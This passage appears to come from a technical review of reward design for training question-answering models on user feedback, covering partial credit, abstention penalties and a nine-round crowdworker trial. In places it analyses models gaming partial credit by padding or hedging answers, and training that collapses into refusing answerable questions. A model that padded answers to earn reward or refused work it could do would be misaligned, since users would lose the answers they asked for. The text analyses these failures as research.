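|---|---|---|---|---|---|
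| Declares the question unanswerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Declares the question answerable | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Selects this text span | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.545 | 0.09 |

A reply of "unanswerable" earns 1 if the user marks it correct and −1 if the user marks it wrong. One user asked how large a sea was at its peak volume, but the paragraph was about the course of a river, and the user marked the reply correct. Another user asked what percentage of people in Reno are White. The model replied "unanswerable" although the paragraph gave the figure as 74.2%, and the user marked the reply wrong.

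Gao and colleagues chose this large penalty because models in their pilot studies declared too many questions unanswerable. A large penalty is also safer here than for a text span because the decision has only two options. Any probability that "unanswerable" loses goes to "answerable", which the mark implies is right. The pilot studies may still be a poor guide to other models. The model that began the nine-round trial had the opposite fault, declaring only 5.5% of questions unanswerable when the true share was 35–40%.

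When a user marks the answer "unanswerable" as "partially correct", the reward is 0, so the mark doesn't affect the model's training. This is appropriate because the written guidelines don't define the mark for this answer, and the user may only be expressing doubt.

**Declaring a question answerable.** This first decision gets a reward of 1 if the user marks the selected span correct, because the paragraph must then contain an answer. It also gets 1 if the user marks the span partially correct. "Alban" was an incomplete answer to the question about St Albans, but the model was right that the question was answerable.

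A wrong span earns 0 because the mark doesn't show whether the model was wrong to answer at all or only chose the wrong span. When one user asked which state Ulm is in, the model selected "Bavaria". The printed part of the paragraph places the twin city of Neu-Ulm in Bavaria but doesn't name Ulm's state, so the better reply may have been "unanswerable", and a negative reward would have been deserved. If the model had selected "4 March 1193" for Saladin's cause of death, the user would also have marked it wrong, but a negative reward would have been harmful because the paragraph did contain the answer.

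For span selection, a correct span gets a reward of 1, a partially correct span 0.5, and a wrong span −0.1. The model therefore learns to repeat both correct and partially correct spans, but the partially correct ones half as strongly. The small penalty for a wrong span limits how much probability moves to spans that no one has checked.

When training on logged answers, the effect of a label depends on z as well as on the middle value, m. In the map, the first and third rows have almost the same m (0.5 and 0.545), but "partially correct" has no effect in the first and reinforces the answer in the third because their z values differ.

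It also departs from the usual policy gradient for a sequence of decisions, which credits the first decision with everything that follows. That would have lowered the reward for the "answerable" decision by 0.1 whenever the span was wrong. Gao and colleagues instead multiply each decision's gradient by its own reward, so the model doesn't learn to decline questions because it chose a bad span. A version of the model without the separate first decision had to use the third row for every reply, including "unanswerable".

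Another way to assign credit is to ask the user about each part. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) did this with a system that turns questions about a map into database queries. An interface broke each query into plain statements, such as the name of the town, and people answered yes or no to each one. The software then applied each answer to the matching words in the query, so it could reinforce the right town without reinforcing the wrong type of building. The system trained this way did better than one that learned only from the completely correct queries. Judging a whole query took people 16.4 seconds on average. One click on "partially correct" takes much less time, but the developer has to guess which part was right.

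### How much the exact values matter

Gao and colleagues chose the 2023 reward values through pilot studies. None of the variants they later deployed changed only the rewards, so the trial can't show whether 0.5 was better than 0.3, or −0.1 better than −0.3.

In the 2022 simulations, software compared the model's answer with an annotated one and gave a reward of 1 for an exact match and −0.1 for anything else. Gao and colleagues also tried other reward values and found no significant difference in performance, though negative rewards gave slightly higher scores consistently across their set-ups.

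This is reassuring for a developer who must pick a number with little data. It fits the analysis above, since the starting models already had some training and a small penalty does little harm. But it doesn't show that every map works. The failures observed by Joachims et al. and Le Roux et al. came from a much larger share of negative reward or from leaving out the importance weights.

Gao and colleagues also simulated partial credit, using the F1 score in place of the all-or-nothing reward. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the annotated one. If the annotated answer were "first British saint Alban", the answer "Alban" would contain no wrong words but only one of the four right ones, for an F1 score of 0.4. An answer with no words in common still received −0.1.

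Partial credit did not improve learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that too few answers received it to make a difference. In one check, about 85% of the scores were either 0 or 1. They saw a similar pattern in all six datasets, and also with BLEU, another measure of overlap. The result is therefore weak evidence about the right value for "partially correct" when such answers are common. Word overlap is also a crude substitute for a user's judgement. "A fever on 4 March 1193" would lose marks for its extra words, and so would a longer answer that a user found more helpful.

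## How much a partially correct answer should earn

The reward for "partially correct" matters most when a model can choose between a safe answer and a risky one. In the Saladin example, a model that is unsure which detail answers the question can risk selecting only "a fever", or it can select the whole phrase, "a fever on 4 March 1193 at Damascus", which users should mark partially correct because it includes irrelevant material.

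### The commitment threshold

Suppose the short answer is correct with probability p and otherwise wrong, and users always mark the long answer partially correct. The short answer has the higher expected reward if

p × r_C + (1 − p) × r_W > r_P

Subtracting r_W from both sides and dividing by r_C − r_W gives

p > (r_P − r_W) / (r_C − r_W) = m

A model should therefore commit to a specific answer only when its confidence exceeds the middle value, m. If it is 75% sure of "a fever", it does best to give that answer when m is 0.5 or 0.545, but to select the whole stretch when m is 0.8.

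The table shows the effect over many questions, assuming that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that every question has a safe answer.

| m | Safe answers | Committed and correct | Committed and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.545 | 54.5% | 35.1% | 10.3% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Raising m from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents most of the remaining wrong answers but halves the number of fully correct ones, and the model pads or hedges four answers in five. A system that writes its own answers could do the same by being vague, for instance by saying Saladin died "in the late twelfth century" when a user wants the date.

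In practice, safe answers are sometimes wrong, and committed answers are sometimes partially correct. If the safe answer is partially correct with probability s and otherwise wrong, and the committed answer is partially correct with probability q, the model should commit when p > m × (s − q). With m = 0.8, s = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.48. A high m therefore does less harm when safe answers are less reliable.

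A developer can choose m, the reward for a partially correct answer, by asking what chance of a fully correct answer a user would need before giving up a guaranteed partially correct one. If the user would need a 60% chance, m should be 0.6. But the "partially correct" label covers several faults. Padding takes the reader a few seconds to get past when the system highlights the text in its paragraph, which would justify a high m, while a missing item in a list of drug interactions could justify an m near zero.

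The threshold describes the best policy, but training may not find that policy. In the 2023 trial, the system always showed its top answer and used no baseline, so padded and committed answers to the same question were never compared directly. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and −0.1, a padded answer becomes more likely every time a user marks it partially correct. A committed answer has an expected reward of 1.1p − 0.1, so it also becomes more likely on average whenever p is above 0.09. The model may therefore keep giving whichever kind of answer it starts with, even if that means committed answers that are usually wrong. For m to work as a threshold, the model has to try both kinds of answer, on the same question or on similar ones.

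### When the middle outcome is no answer

Most of the recent experiments with three reward values put abstention in the middle. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. (Here λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, unrelated to the λ in the image experiment.) The same formula gives a threshold of

m = (0 + λ) / (1 + λ) = λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 gives 0.5, 1.2 gives 0.545, and 4 gives 0.8. In these experiments, software sets the rewards by comparing answers with known solutions, so the results avoid most of the noise in users' marks.

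In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call this scheme Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

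They also trained a larger model on difficult school mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while correct answers fell by only one percentage point, from 88.6% to 87.6%. Raising it to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Going from 1 to 10 is worthwhile where errors are very harmful, but not for most everyday questions.

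Telling models about the penalty was not enough to produce this effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried it with eleven existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still gave wrong answers to more than 10% of questions. Newer models may respond better.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used λ = 1 with group-relative training on factual questions. They also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1, so this is one of the most direct tests of the middle value. The results below are for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which also received retrieved documents. Before training, it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

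| Reward for abstaining | m | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising m from 0 to 0.5 halved the wrong answers but reduced correct answers by 3.7 points. Raising it further to 0.75 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct ones by another 6.1, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but their main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it weights the three outcomes exactly as that reward does. A developer who weights them differently could reasonably choose another row.

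The right reward also depends on the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models to answer multiple-choice medical questions under four different rewards for abstaining. The share of "I don't know" answers was as follows.

| Reward for abstaining | m | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
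| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but the jump in the Granite column is too large to be due to chance. Before training, Granite answered about 45% of the questions correctly and Qwen about 65%, so an m of 0.5 was above Granite's accuracy and below Qwen's. A developer who copies a reward map from another system should first check how often their own model is right.

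A model also has to produce the middle outcome before training can reinforce it. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time on open-ended mathematics problems. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, although a third of its answers were wrong.

### Training that collapses into constant abstention

When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty λ to 20 in the puzzle experiment, the model stopped answering altogether and so earned 0. A better policy was available, since the model they had trained with λ = 10 earned an average of 0.559 when scored with λ = 20.

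Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can fail to find the better policy. Suppose half the questions are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.2. With λ = 4.5 the threshold is 0.82, so the model should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. At the start, when the model answers nearly everything, the hard questions discourage answering much more strongly than the easy ones encourage it. Because the model uses the same parameters for both, it becomes less willing to answer the easy questions too.

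Once the model has almost stopped answering, it has trouble recovering. If it answers with probability a, a small change in its underlying score changes that probability in proportion to a × (1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. It multiplies the gradients from both the reward and the KL penalty that should keep the model near its original behaviour, so both gradients shrink as the model stops answering. The average reward climbs from −1.475 towards 0 over the same period, so a developer who watches only that curve will see what looks like steady improvement.

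The analysis requires that answering everything loses reward on average, that the questions share parameters in a way that limits how sharply the model can separate them, and that abstention is one of the actions the model learns to choose. Che and colleagues tested the result on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed into abstention within ten steps and began to answer again only after more than 6,000.

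Group-relative training has a further problem if it divides by the standard deviation: the size of the penalty then has no effect in a group with only two outcomes. If seven of eight replies abstain and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether λ is 1 or 20. Once answers are rare, the effective threshold is therefore 0.5, whatever the developer intended. Even with λ = 4.5, training would then encourage the model to answer when it is only 60% sure.

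Wei and colleagues avoided a complete collapse. Che and colleagues attribute this partly to Wei's choice of λ = 1, which makes the effective threshold equal the intended one. Wei's model with retrieved documents was also right more often than wrong before training, so answering everything did not lose reward. But a penalty of 1 is not always safe. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026, not the group behind the 2023 trial) applied the same rewards to Qwen2.5-7B on questions it usually got wrong. Abstentions rose to 83%, and correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

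Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, c. It receives a reward for being correct plus a Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the Brier score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The correctness reward has to be larger than 1. Otherwise, a model could score well by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The released system then withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold.

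This method raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered in tests. Developers can also change the threshold without retraining the model. A small trained component reads confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model outputs as text.

The same collapse could in principle happen with safe answers that users mark partially correct. If committed answers earn less than padded ones on average, a model could learn to pad every answer, even when it knows the correct one, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. No one has tested this with users' marks. Safe answers are also harder to produce than "I don't know", which a model can give to any question.

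### A middle reward that depends on the question

When training produces several answers to each question, it can use them to estimate the model's chance of being right and adjust the reward for abstaining. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate p̂, the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct, and set the middle reward, given for abstaining, to 1 − 2p̂. Abstaining therefore earns +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

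This doesn't change the threshold. With rewards of 1 and −1, an attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when 1 − 2p̂ > 2p̂ − 1, which again means p̂ < 0.5. The incentive is stronger, though, because the gap in reward between abstaining and answering doubles.

Putting the variable reward directly into a group raised the group average on hard questions, which lowered the advantage of the few correct answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with the usual rewards of 1, 0 and −1, then add 1 − 2p̂ only to the advantages of abstaining replies.

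The variable rewards did better than TruthRL's fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. Average accuracy was almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%). A result of 17 out of 31 from a single training run is weak evidence of an improvement.

KARL uses a cruder rule with larger effects. If any answer in the group is correct, abstaining earns −1, and if none is, it earns +1. Early in training, some questions also use a reward that gives abstentions no advantage over wrong answers, so that the model first learns to answer what it can. On the NaturalQuestions benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers with KARL, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under fixed rewards. Correct answers increased more than wrong ones, but a developer who counts a wrong answer as twice as bad as a correct one is good would prefer the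 fixed rewards.

Both methods need several checked answers to the same question, so a system that gets only one mark per question would have to rely on a reward model's estimates.

### Why "partly right" and "no answer" need different values

Giving partial answers and abstentions the same reward is a problem, even though both fall between correct and wrong. A model can always abstain, but a partially correct answer requires some knowledge, and the attempt may fail.

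Put all four outcomes on one scale, with 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct one, m for a partially correct one and b for an abstention. If an attempt at a partial answer succeeds with probability s and is otherwise wrong, it beats abstaining when

s × m > b

If a partially correct answer earns the same reward as saying nothing (m = b), the model should offer one only when s is greater than 1, which is impossible. Even a model that is 90% sure its partial answer is useful would do better to say nothing. With m = 0.5 and b = 0.3, it should offer the partial answer whenever s is above 0.6.

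A partial answer also usually tells the user more than "I don't know" does, so by default it should earn more than an abstention. "Alban" told the person asking about St Albans most of what they wanted to know. But an abstention can deserve the higher reward when incomplete information is dangerous. Someone who is told a drug's dose but not its warning may be worse off than someone who gets no answer and asks a pharmacist.

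An abstention can also be right or wrong. The 2023 reward map makes this distinction, because users could check the paragraph to see whether "unanswerable" was justified. The abstention experiments described above mostly give the same reward whether or not the refusal was justified. Developers should use the user's verdict where the user can check the refusal, and a fixed value for b only where the user can't.

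### Whether partial credit speeds up learning

A middle reward could be useful even if it doesn't change the best policy, because a model might learn faster from "nearly right" than from "wrong". The evidence is mixed, and the benefit depends on whether the signal identifies which part of the answer was right.

F1 rewards did not help in Gao and colleagues' 2022 simulations, but few answers there received partial credit. "Partially correct" marks were just as uncommon in the first round of the trial with people, so changing r_P alone would probably have had a similarly small effect on learning speed.

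Marks on individual parts of an answer give more information than a single mark for the whole answer. In Lawrence and Riezler's map-query system, a query for the number of railway stations in the west of Paris has 12 tokens. If one token is wrong, separate rewards let the model learn from the other 11 without reinforcing the mistake. A single reward of 0 would teach it nothing about the correct tokens, and a single reward of 0.5 would reinforce the wrong token along with them.

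Nine people judged 995 queries part by part and found 531 completely correct. Lawrence and Riezler also simulated feedback on 22,765 queries by comparing each token with the correct one. The table gives the F1 score of the answers that the trained system's queries returned. "Self-normalised" training divides by the average probability of the logged queries to stop the model from repeating its log.

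| Training signal | Feedback from people | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Completely correct queries, used as examples | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One reward per query, self-normalised | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| One reward per token | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| One reward per token, self-normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With simulated feedback, separate rewards for tokens added about 2 points without self-normalisation and 1.5 with it. With human feedback, the gains were 0.07 and 0.43 points, and the 0.07 gain is well within the variation between training runs. The log of human feedback may have been too small to show a clear difference.

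The comparison also involves a switch from probabilities to log probabilities, which Lawrence and Riezler (2018) made in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing* so that they could split the reward between tokens. Log probabilities give unlikely queries larger updates, which may account for some of the gain.

Still, the corrections were the kind one would expect. About 90% of the answers that human feedback fixed involved a wrong map label in a query that could otherwise be largely correct. For example, when asked for the closest florist to Manchester within walking distance, the starting model searched for general retail land, while the trained model searched for florists.

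When the answer is a text span, a user could cross out any irrelevant words, which would give the same kind of signal. Incomplete answers are harder to correct this way because the user can't mark words that are missing.

Adding more grades can even slow learning if they don't show where the fault lies. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge pairs of solutions to coding problems by rating each one on either a four-point scale or a scale from 0 to 10. Its average accuracy was 56% with the four-point scale and 37% with the 0-to-10 scale. They suggest that small differences in partial credit produced gradients too weak to learn from. But the scale affected both the ratings the model had to produce and the reward it received, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

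### Partial credit against a group average

Group-relative training makes a partially correct answer more likely when its reward is above the group's average and less likely when it is below. With rewards of 1 for correct, 0.5 for partially correct and −0.1 for wrong, a partially correct answer has an advantage of +0.45 if the other three answers in its group are wrong and −0.375 if they are correct. The model therefore learns to prefer partially correct answers on questions it can't yet answer correctly, and to stop giving them once it can.

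Garg and colleagues object to the first half of this, arguing that a failed answer should never gain probability just because the others in its group were worse. In their task, the model rated a correct solution and a wrong one. It earned 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct one higher, −1 for rating the two equally or slightly preferring the wrong one, and −2 for strongly preferring the wrong one. In one group, the average reward was −1.125, so a judgement that earned −1 had an advantage of +0.125. In a sample batch from early in training, 18% of all judgements were failures with a positive advantage.

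The paper's method, CoRPO, sets the baseline to the group average or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. The paper uses a threshold of 0, which changes the advantage in that example from +0.125 to −1.

The choice of floor determines whether a partially correct answer counts as a success. The table shows the advantage of a partially correct answer when correct, partially correct and wrong answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and −0.1, respectively.

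| Rest of the group | No floor | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.5 | Floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One correct, two wrong | +0.175 | +0.175 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Three correct | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.5 |

A floor of 0 makes no difference to partially correct answers in these groups. Wrong answers can't gain even without a floor, because the lowest reward is never above the average. A floor of 0.5 is a reasonable compromise if developers want to stop reinforcing partially correct answers without penalizing them on questions where the model produces nothing better.

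CoRPO's results were modest. The table compares it with ordinary group-relative training, giving the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | No floor | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The floor lowered scores by about 1.5 points on the kind of problem the model had trained on. It raised them by 1.5 points in one transfer to a new kind of problem and by almost nothing in the other. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but the test sets had only 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, so differences this small could be due to chance.

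Rewarding a partially correct answer is useful when it brings the model closer to a correct one. If a group contains one partially correct answer and three wrong ones, counting "partially correct" as wrong gives all four the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. Giving the partially correct answer "Alban" a positive advantage would make the model more likely to answer from the right part of the paragraph, and later attempts might then include "the first British saint". Once a correct answer like that appears in a group, it raises the average reward and lowers the advantage of "Alban".

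Partial credit is harmful when a model can earn it by avoiding the problem. In the judging task, a model can raise its reward from −2 to −1 by giving the two solutions similar ratings, without getting any better at telling which is correct. A model can also learn to pad its answers by selecting longer stretches of text, without learning which words matter. If padded answers replace the short ones, no correct answer appears in the group, and the group's average reward never rises enough to discourage padding.

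Developers can tell these cases apart by tracking questions on which most of the model's answers are partially correct. If fully correct answers become more common over the next few rounds, partial credit is helping. If the partial answers only become longer or vaguer, r_P is too high. This check matters more when the system learns from single marks without a baseline, because a positive r_P then reinforces a partial answer every time, even after the model has learned a better one.

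## The nine-round question-answering trial

### Simulated users

Before collecting feedback from people, Gao and colleagues simulated it in 2022 with six datasets in which every question already had an annotated answer. They trained a small language model on a few of those answers, then had it answer the training questions one after another. Software gave each answer a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the annotated answer and −0.1 otherwise, for a total of between 62,000 and 117,000 rewards per dataset.

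The table shows F1 scores before and after online learning from these marks. The last column gives the score of a model trained on all the annotated answers.

| Dataset | Starting from 64 annotated answers | Starting from 1,024 | All annotated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 18.0 → 81.6 | 78.0 → 85.2 | 92.3 |
| HotpotQA | 24.8 → 67.5 | 66.2 → 70.5 | 80.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 21.8 → 61.8 | 61.8 → 67.9 | 81.2 |
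| NewsQA | 20.6 → 1.1 | 55.1 → 56.3 | 71.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 → 17.5 | 34.2 → 62.1 | 78.6 |
| SearchQA | 34.4 → 3.1 | 65.0 → 70.3 | 83.8 |

On the first three datasets, which all use Wikipedia text, even the weakest starting models gained 40 points or more. These gains did not require many positive marks. In an offline version of the SQuAD run, only 5% of the starting model's answers earned a reward of 1. Training on those roughly 4,300 confirmed answers and about 82,000 rejections raised the score from 18.0 to 78.2.

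On the other three datasets, learning from the weakest initial model failed. Gao and colleagues suspect the annotations caused this. TriviaQA and SearchQA use questions matched automatically to web text, so the annotated words may not answer the question in that passage. People annotated NewsQA, but human performance on it is only 69.4 F1. The simulated feedback also depends on position, so a model that selects a second occurrence of the right name in the passage earns −0.1.

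Poor annotations can't be the whole explanation, though. With 1,024 starting answers, online learning raised the scores on TriviaQA and SearchQA, while offline learning from the same starting models and annotations lowered them to 7.5 and 4.1. On the Wikipedia datasets, offline learning from 1,024 answers did slightly better than online learning, so neither method is safer in general.

The results also depended on which starting examples happened to be chosen. Gao and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA run with five different sets of 64 answers. Four of the models finished between 66.8 and 69.7, while the fifth started at 6.7 and fell to 1.4. The large TriviaQA gain in the table came from an unusually weak starting model. Four others, each trained on a different set of 1,024 answers, started between 55.1 and 63.0 and gained only 2 to 7 points.

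A developer with no annotated answers for a new subject can start with a model trained on another dataset. Gao and colleagues tried 30 combinations of source and target datasets, and 22 gained more than 2 points. A model trained on SearchQA rose from 45 to 84 on SQuAD, but one trained on SQuAD fell from 23.5 to 4.2 on SearchQA.

Campos, Cho and colleagues had already used simulated yes-or-no marks to improve a system in *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (2020). Their method samples 50 answers to each question on every pass through the data and needs a mark on each. Real users won't supply that many, so the 2022 simulations, which used a single mark per question, were a more useful test. Those simulations still used tens of thousands of marks, while the trial with people would have fewer than two thousand.

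### How the trial worked

For the 2023 trial, Gao and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $0.65 each time they asked a question and marked the reply. A worker chose one of four topics, such as Saladin, then one of four aspects of it, such as his death, and wrote a question before seeing the matching Wikipedia paragraph. As a result, 35–40% of the test questions had no answer in the text.

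The model was DeBERTaV3, a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. Gao and colleagues first trained it on 512 annotated questions from SQuAD2, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. They then collected about 200 marks in each round. During training, they replayed marks from earlier rounds to help keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from them.

For a reply that selects a span, the update follows the gradient

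α₁ × r₁ × ∇log P(answerable) + α₂ × r₂ × ∇log P(span) + γ × ∇H

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two decisions, each α is the clipped importance weight for one decision, H is the entropy of the first decision, and γ sets the weight of the entropy term. When the model replies "unanswerable", the first term uses the probability of that reply and the second term disappears.

The formula printed in the paper lacks the logarithms that the policy gradient requires, though Gao and colleagues include them on their conference poster. Without the logarithms, every update would be multiplied by the answer's current probability, so a "correct" mark on an answer with probability 0.2 would have a fifth of its proper effect.

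Marks alone can't show whether the system is improving, so Gao and colleagues also collected a test set. After some workers wrote a question, the software asked them to find the answer themselves instead of showing them the model's reply. Workers didn't know beforehand which would happen, so the test questions were of the same kind as those the system answered. Two more people then annotated each test question. The nine rounds produced 869 test questions.

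The trial also used a third set, of 402 annotated questions from the pilot studies. In every round, Gao and colleagues tried different learning rates, training lengths and values of γ, and kept the model with the highest F1 on this development set. In their released code, *qa from hf*, that model is also the starting point for the next round. Each round's search took about 105 hours on one graphics card. Copying the method therefore requires several hundred expert answers for tuning, in addition to the 512 needed to start. Some of the improvement may come from this tuning, particularly of γ, which affects how readily the model declares questions unanswerable.

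### What changed over nine rounds

Users marked 1,831 replies in all. The table compares their marks in the first and last rounds, and the test scores of the starting and final models.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "correct" | 47.71% | 69.35% |
| Marked "partially correct" | 11.47% | 14.57% |
| Marked "wrong" | 40.82% | 16.08% |
| F1, all test questions | 39.22 | 66.56 |
| F1, answerable questions | 55.43 | 62 |
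| F1, unanswerable questions | 12.5 | 74.09 |
| Accuracy in deciding whether a question is answerable | 65.02% | 80.32% |

Performance dipped in round 3 and again in rounds 5 to 7, but recovered each time. The share of "partially correct" marks stayed roughly stable, so the share of "correct" marks grew by about as much as the share of "wrong" marks fell. Some partially correct answers may still have become fully correct while formerly wrong ones became partially correct.

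Most of the gain came from learning when to decline to answer. The F1 scores in the table imply that about 38% of the test questions were unanswerable. At that share, they account for about 23 of the 27 points of overall improvement. Most of the improvement also came early. The first round of training alone raised F1 on unanswerable questions from 12.5 to 64.02, which added about 19 points overall.

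The starting model rarely declined to answer. It chose correctly between answering and declining 65% of the time, barely better than the 62% it would have scored by always answering. After the first round of training, it declared 42% of questions unanswerable, which was slightly too many, and then settled at around 38%.

A developer might have fixed a fault this simple without user feedback, by lowering the confidence required for the model to declare a question unanswerable until the rate of such answers looked right on the development set. Gao and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the 23 points required feedback from users.

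The starting model was also worse than most. When Gao and colleagues trained ten models on different sets of 512 SQuAD2 questions, their average F1 on unanswerable questions was 38.6, against 12.5 for the model they deployed. The standard deviation was 24.4, so 12.5 is not an outlier, but a typical starting model would have had less room to improve.

The improvement on answerable questions, from 55.43 to 62, is better evidence that the model learned from the marks how to find answers. The score rose even though the model declined far more often and each answerable question it declines scores zero, so its span selection on the questions it did answer probably improved by more than 6.6 points.

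Gao and colleagues also tested each version on TyDiQA, a similar existing dataset. Scores rose in the early rounds. They later slipped a little, probably because the model was adapting to its own users, whose questions were answerable more often than TyDiQA's.

### Ruling out a change in the users

The share of "correct" marks could rise even if the model doesn't improve. Over nine rounds, workers might learn which questions the system handles well and ask more of those, or they might mark answers more leniently.

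To check this, Gao and colleagues brought back the original model in round nine and randomly assigned each new question to either the original or the newest version. Of the marks the original received, 47.85% were "correct", almost exactly the same as in round one, compared with 69.35% for the newest version. With about 200 marks for each version, a gap of more than ten points would rarely occur by chance.

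This is the strongest evidence in the trial, because the same pool of people marked both versions in the same period. It also shows that the marks are usable despite errors, which Gao and colleagues found in 18% of a sample from the first round. It doesn't identify which part of the procedure was responsible, because the newest model differed from the original in both its tuning and its training on marks.

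### Four variations on the design

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues ran five systems side by side, again assigning questions at random, and collected 5,079 more interactions. One repeated the original design over five rounds and improved in much the same way. The other four each used a modified version of that design.

A weaker initial model began with 128 annotated questions instead of 512. The share of its answers marked "correct" rose from 26.67% to 55.61%, a larger increase than in the nine-round trial, but it never caught up with the standard model. At this scale, a few hundred expert answers at the start still helped.

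Another system retrained after every 100 marks, for ten rounds instead of five. It performed about as well as the standard system, although the share of questions it declared unanswerable varied slightly more. Updating twice as often brought no clear benefit and required more rounds of tuning.

One version of the system had no separate answerability decision, so "unanswerable" competed directly with the spans as one more possible answer. By the end, this version recognised 65% of the unanswerable questions, against 80% for the standard system, and wrongly declined 29% of the answerable ones, against 25%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the separate decision is crucial. But removing it also reduced the penalty for wrongly replying "unanswerable" from 1 to 0.1, so the weaker result could come from the model's design, the reward map, or both.

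The best of the five systems was first trained on the full training set of NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles that contains no unanswerable questions. Gao and colleagues then added an untrained component to decide whether a question could be answered. In the first round, they had the system reply "unanswerable" to a random 10% of questions so that users would mark some of those replies. The result agrees with the transfer experiments in the simulations. The model had learned to find answers from a large dataset from another source, and a few hundred user marks were enough for it to learn when to reply "unanswerable".

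### One large round or several small ones

Collecting marks over repeated rounds is more work than collecting them all at once, so Gao and colleagues compared the two methods. They gathered 800 marks on the starting model's replies and trained the model on them in a single round. The other models in the table received about the same number of marks, spread over several rounds.

| Training schedule | F1, all questions | F1, answerable | F1, unanswerable | Declared unanswerable |
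|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 800 | 56.57 | 60.73 | 49.70 | 24.97% |
| Four rounds of 200 | 64.34 | 56.93 | 79.01 | 41.41% |
| Eight rounds of 100 | 63.13 | 56.98 | 75.31 | 40.79% |

The single-round model did worse overall because it still declined to answer too rarely. With bandit data, users mark only the replies the model gives. The starting model replied "unanswerable" to only about 7% of questions, so roughly 55 of 800 marks were for that reply. In the other schedules, the first update made the reply much more common, and users then marked hundreds of examples of it.

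The model trained in a single large round scored nearly 4 points higher on answerable questions because it declined fewer of them. If users mind an unnecessary refusal more than a wrong answer, the overall F1 score overstates the advantage of several rounds.

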